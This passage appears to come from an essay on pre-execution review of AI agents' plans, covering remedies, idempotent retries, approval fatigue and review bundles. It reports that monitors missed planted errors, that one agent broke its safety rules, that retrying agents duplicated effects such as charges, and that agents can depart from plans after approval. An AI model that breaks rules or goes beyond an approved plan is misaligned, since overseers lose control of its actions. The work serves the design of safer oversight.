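However, Boston and colleagues had planted errors in the documents, and the monitors could not tell runs with these errors from clean runs because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid them. Sorting by severity reduces the number of rows a person reads, but it cannot reveal errors that nobody found. Boston and colleagues also applied the method after the system had run, so their study provides no direct evidence about reviewing a plan beforehand.

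### Remedies and the approval itself

For an AI agent, changes to equipment seem the most dependable of the kinds of remedy Embrey suggested. Railway's delay applies to every agent and every token, whereas an instruction to be careful depends on the agent following it. When asked to explain itself, PocketOS's agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

The remedy column should also include what the agent does when a step fails, because retrying can add an error. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let an agent's operation succeed but blocked the confirmation. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. In the invoice plan, repeating "delete the 40,000 oldest invoices" after a lost confirmation would delete another 40,000, whereas repeating "delete the invoices on this list" would do nothing because those invoices would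 already be gone.

Sah and colleagues also tried labelling each request so that the receiving system could detect repeats. On three of the 12 tasks the receiving system supported these labels, and agents that had managed the task without a fault then recovered every time. For renewing a subscription, the recovery rate rose from 40% to 100%. On most of the other tasks the receiving system ignored the label, so it had no effect. The main experiment used two small models, but the duplicates result mostly from how the connection is designed. An analyst who proposes such a label has to check that the receiving database supports it.

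Approval by a person requires the least engineering of any remedy, and it is easy to overuse. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, and it would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. A company with 100 such runs a day would receive nearly 160 requests daily, and people who see that many soon stop reading them.

Some people already skim longer plans. In *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how people plan work with coding agents, six participants described skimming the plan, limiting the time they spent on it or just approving it. One would read at most a page. Approvers would treat a full table of 50 questions the same way, so they should see only the critical rows, with the evidence for each recovery entry.

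*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, describes the closest published equivalent. Its review bundle contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network, rollback steps and triggers, and links to the evidence. These correspond fairly well to SHERPA's recovery and remedy columns. The bundle has no list of error modes, so it shows how to reverse a change but doesn't prompt anyone to ask what could go wrong at each step. A table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does link failure modes to causes, warning signs and controls, but for a whole AI system rather than the steps of one plan.

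*Waypoint* also found that an agent can depart from a plan after the user accepts it. One participant barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. If an approver accepts the deletion of 40,000 invoices, the database should receive the invoice numbers with the approval and block any other deletion.
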